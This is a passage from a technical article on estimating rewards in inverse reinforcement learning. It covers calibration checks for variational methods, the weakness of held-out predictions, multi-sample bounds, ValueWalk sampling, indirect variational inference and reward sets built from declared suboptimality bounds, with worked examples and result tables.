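4. Record whether its 90% interval contains the reward drawn in step 1, and repeat.

An exact method's 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time, so in 100 repetitions, usually between 84 and 96 of the intervals would contain it. The mean-field q on the ridge would cover the true reward size only 18% of the time, so even 20 repetitions would be enough to detect the error. The test of AVRIL and QVIRL in 100 random gridworlds checked coverage in this way, but a method that returned the prior would also have passed.

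The analyst can learn more by recording how much of q's probability lies below the true value each time. For an exact method, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near both 0 and 1 if q is too narrow, and towards one end if it is off-centre. Yao and colleagues suggest checking only for lopsidedness when the analyst needs a good point estimate and can tolerate a wrong width.

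The result is an average over everything the prior could generate, so a method can pass and still be miscalibrated on the demonstrations at hand. *Posterior SBC* (2025) addresses this by checking calibration conditional on the observed data. Repeated refitting takes a lot of computation, but almost none with a trained encoder. Neither version tests the Boltzmann model itself, because the simulated demonstrators follow it by construction.

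### Why held-out predictions are a weak check

Many researchers judge a variational method by how well it predicts new data. In *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2022) tested how informative this measure is. They simulated series of 11,000 observations with two hidden quantities, a drifting level and a volatility (the typical size of the random fluctuations around that level). They compared exact Bayesian inference by sampling with two variational methods. One approximates the parameters' posterior but samples the hidden quantities from their exact posterior given the parameters. The other approximates both posteriors.

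| | Volatility error, constant volatility | Log score, constant volatility | Volatility error, changing volatility | Log score, changing volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.050 | −1.260 | 0.023 | −1.268 |
| Hidden quantities sampled | 0.052 | −1.261 | 0.032 | −1.271 |
| Hidden quantities approximated | 0.098 | −1.262 | 0.223 | −1.301 |

The log score is the average log-probability density of the next observation over 10,000 predictions. With constant volatility, the full approximation doubled the error in the hidden volatility but lowered the log score by only 0.002 nats per prediction. With changing volatility, its error was almost ten times that of exact inference, and its log score was 0.033 nats lower per prediction. This difference adds up to 330 nats over 10,000 predictions but only about 3 over 100, where chance could easily hide it. The differences between methods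 were less clear when Frazier and colleagues evaluated 100 or 1,000 predictions.

Most IRL datasets are closer to the small case. A held-out test is more informative if it includes situations that combine rewards in new ways, such as the road where the fast lane passes close to cyclists.

### Richer families and separate distributions

A correlated normal q removes the independence assumption that mean-field wrongly imposes. For the rewards of 64 gridworld squares, this means fitting 2,080 variances and covariances instead of 64 variances. In Balke and colleagues' earnings models, an encoder that produced correlated distributions needed 2,203 parameters for six years of data and 58,524 for 40 years. For skewed or heavy-tailed posteriors, where correlations do not help, q can be a normalising flow, which passes normal draws through a series of invertible functions that reshape the distribution.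 The functions have to be simple enough for the program to compute the density.

If the problem is a shared or poorly amortised q, fitting q separately to each demonstrator can fix it, and in the thermostat example this removes the whole error. It takes one optimisation per demonstrator each time the reward changes. Taking a few gradient steps from the encoder's output, as in the work on per-user refinement, is a compromise that needs less computation. To save computation in a different way, *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) computes Pareto k for each unit's latent variable, which here would be each demonstrator's β, and uses a threshold of 0.7 to select the units whose approximation needs more work.

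A richer family does not always reduce the bias in θ. In the time-series example, families with smaller gaps sometimes gave worse estimates, so it is worth remeasuring the gap at several values of θ after changing the family.

### Multi-sample bounds

A multi-sample bound keeps the same q but uses it better. For K independent draws β₁ to β_K from q, the objective is

L_K(θ) = E[ ln( (1/K) Σₖ p(τ, βₖ | θ) / q(βₖ) ) ].

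At K = 1 this bound is the ELBO. The bound never decreases as K grows, and it approaches the log-likelihood if q gives some probability to every β that is possible under the posterior.

The two-group population shows how quickly the bias falls. Each person makes one choice, the true reward difference is 1, and q equals the prior for everyone. With unlimited people, the results are as follows:

| Draws K | Gap at the true reward (nats per choice) | Estimated reward difference |
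|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.91 |

The gap falls roughly in proportion to 1/K. The estimate improves more slowly because the likelihood is flat here. A person with β = 4 chooses well almost every time whether the difference is 0.9 or 1, so even a gap of 0.0015 nats leaves the estimate 9% too low.

Hirt and Dellaportas (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning for State Space Models using Variational Inference*, prove a related result for latent variables that change over time. Their method draws K sequences step by step, dropping unlikely ones and duplicating likely ones. For a fixed q, approximating the hidden sequence adds at most a constant divided by K to the total KL divergence.

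A tighter bound can still make the encoder harder to train. Hirt and Dellaportas cite a 2018 result by Rainforth and colleagues that more draws worsen the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for q's parameters. As K grows, the bound approaches the log-likelihood whatever q is, so improving q changes the bound less. The gradient for q's parameters therefore shrinks, and it shrinks faster than its random error. One proposed fix is to use fewer draws for q's gradient than for the rest of the model.

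Extra draws of β cost little, since they share one planning solution, but extra draws of the reward do not share one.

### Sampling with ValueWalk

Sampling from the exact posterior removes the approximating family altogether. ValueWalk, the sampler that served as the reference for QVIRL and AVRIL, makes this affordable for a posterior over rewards by proposing Q-values and calculating the rewards they imply. Let Q be the list of Q-values for all state-action pairs. Let P be the matrix whose entries give the probability that one pair leads to another when the next action is the best one available. The Bellman equation then becomes

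R = (I − γP)Q,

where I is the identity matrix. The density that ValueWalk samples from is

p(Q | D) ∝ p(R) · det(I − γP) · Πₜ exp(βQ(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σ exp(βQ(sₜ,a′)),

where p(R) is the prior on rewards. The determinant corrects for the way the change from rewards to Q-values stretches or compresses volumes. It changes only when the best action changes in some state, and Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting it made no significant difference in practice. They also replace the maximum over actions with a smooth version, so that the density has a gradient everywhere.

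ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current Q-values as the position of a particle and the gradient as a force that pushes it towards regions of high posterior density.

Each state-action pair has its own Q-value, so large problems need an approximation. For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that outputs Q-values, and estimates the average value of the next state from a set of possible successors. If the analyst has only recorded trajectories, that set contains only the observed successor. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The implied reward is then 4.5 too high or too low. Even with these approximations, the control tasks described earlier took hours.

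*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried AVRIL for choosing which demonstrations to request and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for this purpose. The paper used ValueWalk and the older PolicyWalk instead, despite the computation needed to run the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more.

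ValueWalk takes β as given. An analyst could sample ln β along with the Q-values, since the likelihood is equally easy to compute for any β. The sampler would then have to explore the ridge along which reward size and rationality trade off. In the earlier example this ridge is about 14 times as long as it is wide, so each independent sample would probably take longer to produce.

In tests by Frazier and colleagues, a variational method that sampled only the latent variables came close to exact inference and took about half as long as a method that approximated everything.

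### Indirect variational inference

Indirect variational inference, the method of Balke and colleagues, leaves the gap alone and corrects the estimate instead. Let b(θ) be the estimate that variational inference would give if θ were the true parameter. The analyst computes it by simulating data from θ and refitting. Let θ̂ be the variational estimate from the real data. The corrected estimate is the θ for which b(θ) = θ̂, so that simulated data produce the same biased answer as the real data. The search starts at θ̂ and repeats

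θ_new = θ_old − κ( b(θ_old) − θ̂ ),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the size of each step. If simulated data give too low an estimate, θ rises.

The method needs b to be one-to-one, since otherwise several parameters could produce the same biased estimate. The search is guaranteed to converge if θ − κb(θ) is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different values of θ closer together. Balke and colleagues suggest monitoring the distance between b(θ) and θ̂, and lowering κ if the distance stops shrinking. They also use the same random numbers in every simulation so that b does not fluctuate between rounds.

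In their simulations, the correction worked well:

| Parameter | Truth | Variational estimate | Corrected estimate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of earnings (mean-field) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Tail shape of temporary shocks, 6 years (correlated) | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 25 |
| Tail shape of temporary shocks, 40 years (correlated) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 50 |
| Variation in people's noise levels (correlated) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 10 |

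In the last row, where each person has their own noise level, the correction removed only half the bias. Each round requires simulating and refitting the whole model.

Balke and colleagues tested the method only on earnings, so its performance in IRL is unknown, but the two-group population suggests how it might behave. There, the variational estimate with a shared q is 0.263 when the true difference is 1. With κ = 1, the search starts at that estimate, moves to 0.403 and then 0.492, and reaches 0.77 after ten rounds. It needs roughly 60 more rounds to come within 0.01 of the true difference. The search is slow because b is almost flat near 1, where raising the true difference by 0.1 raises the variational estimate by less than 0.005.

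Flatness also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 people making one choice each, the variational estimate has a standard error of 0.018, and correcting the estimate multiplies this error by 22, to 0.39. Maximum likelihood would be just as imprecise, so the biased estimate's small standard error understates the uncertainty. In about a quarter of such samples, more than 75% of the choices would be good, and no reward difference could reproduce the biased estimate.

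The correction depends on simulating demonstrators realistically. If real people do not follow the Boltzmann model, matching the estimate from their demonstrations with simulated Boltzmann demonstrators gives the wrong reward. The correction also can't determine the scale of the reward if the distribution of β is unknown, because two parameters that produce identical behaviour have the same b.

### Reward sets from declared bounds on suboptimality

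Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid the gap by using neither a likelihood nor a distribution over rationality. For each demonstrator k, the analyst specifies a bound εₖ on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. A reward function is compatible with demonstrator k if the shortfall under that reward is at most εₖ. The feasible set contains the rewards compatible with every demonstrator. To fix the scale, the method considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. The bounds become linear constraints that a standard linear program can handle.

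Suppose people choose once among options A, B and C. Ana picks A and B equally often, Ben picks B and C equally often, and the analyst assumes that each person's average reward is at most 0.1 below that of the best option. Rewards of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 are compatible with Ana, who falls short by 0.05, but not with Ben, who falls short by 0.175. Rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are compatible with both.

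If the bounds are correct, the true reward stays in the set, and adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how closely the set matches the rewards for which the true reward's optimal policy is also optimal. They measure the mismatch as the most that this policy falls short of optimal under any reward in the set. If some demonstrator, or mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally, the mismatch is at most the difference between their behaviour and the optimal policy's, plus the corresponding bound.

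The other result does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. It requires that every seriously wrong reward violate at least one demonstrator's bound, and that the bounds be close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls. Demonstrations from several people, each competent in a different part of the task, can then reveal the reward even if none of them pursues it well.

Kim and colleagues tested this in 20-by-20 gridworlds with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Every demonstrator in that comparison had the same fixed β of 1, so the results do not show how a model with latent rationality would have performed.

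The set always contains the reward that values everything equally, since no demonstrator can do worse than optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. With random choice as the baseline, the chosen reward in the example is 0.47 for B and 0.27 each for A and C.

The result depends on the declared bounds. If the true rewards were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, declaring 0.1 for Ben would exclude the true rewards, while a very loose bound would exclude almost nothing. The analyst has to state the bounds in units of the reward they want to infer, which may be no easier than specifying a distribution for β. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. They acknowledge that a more principled way to choose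 the bounds is still needed.
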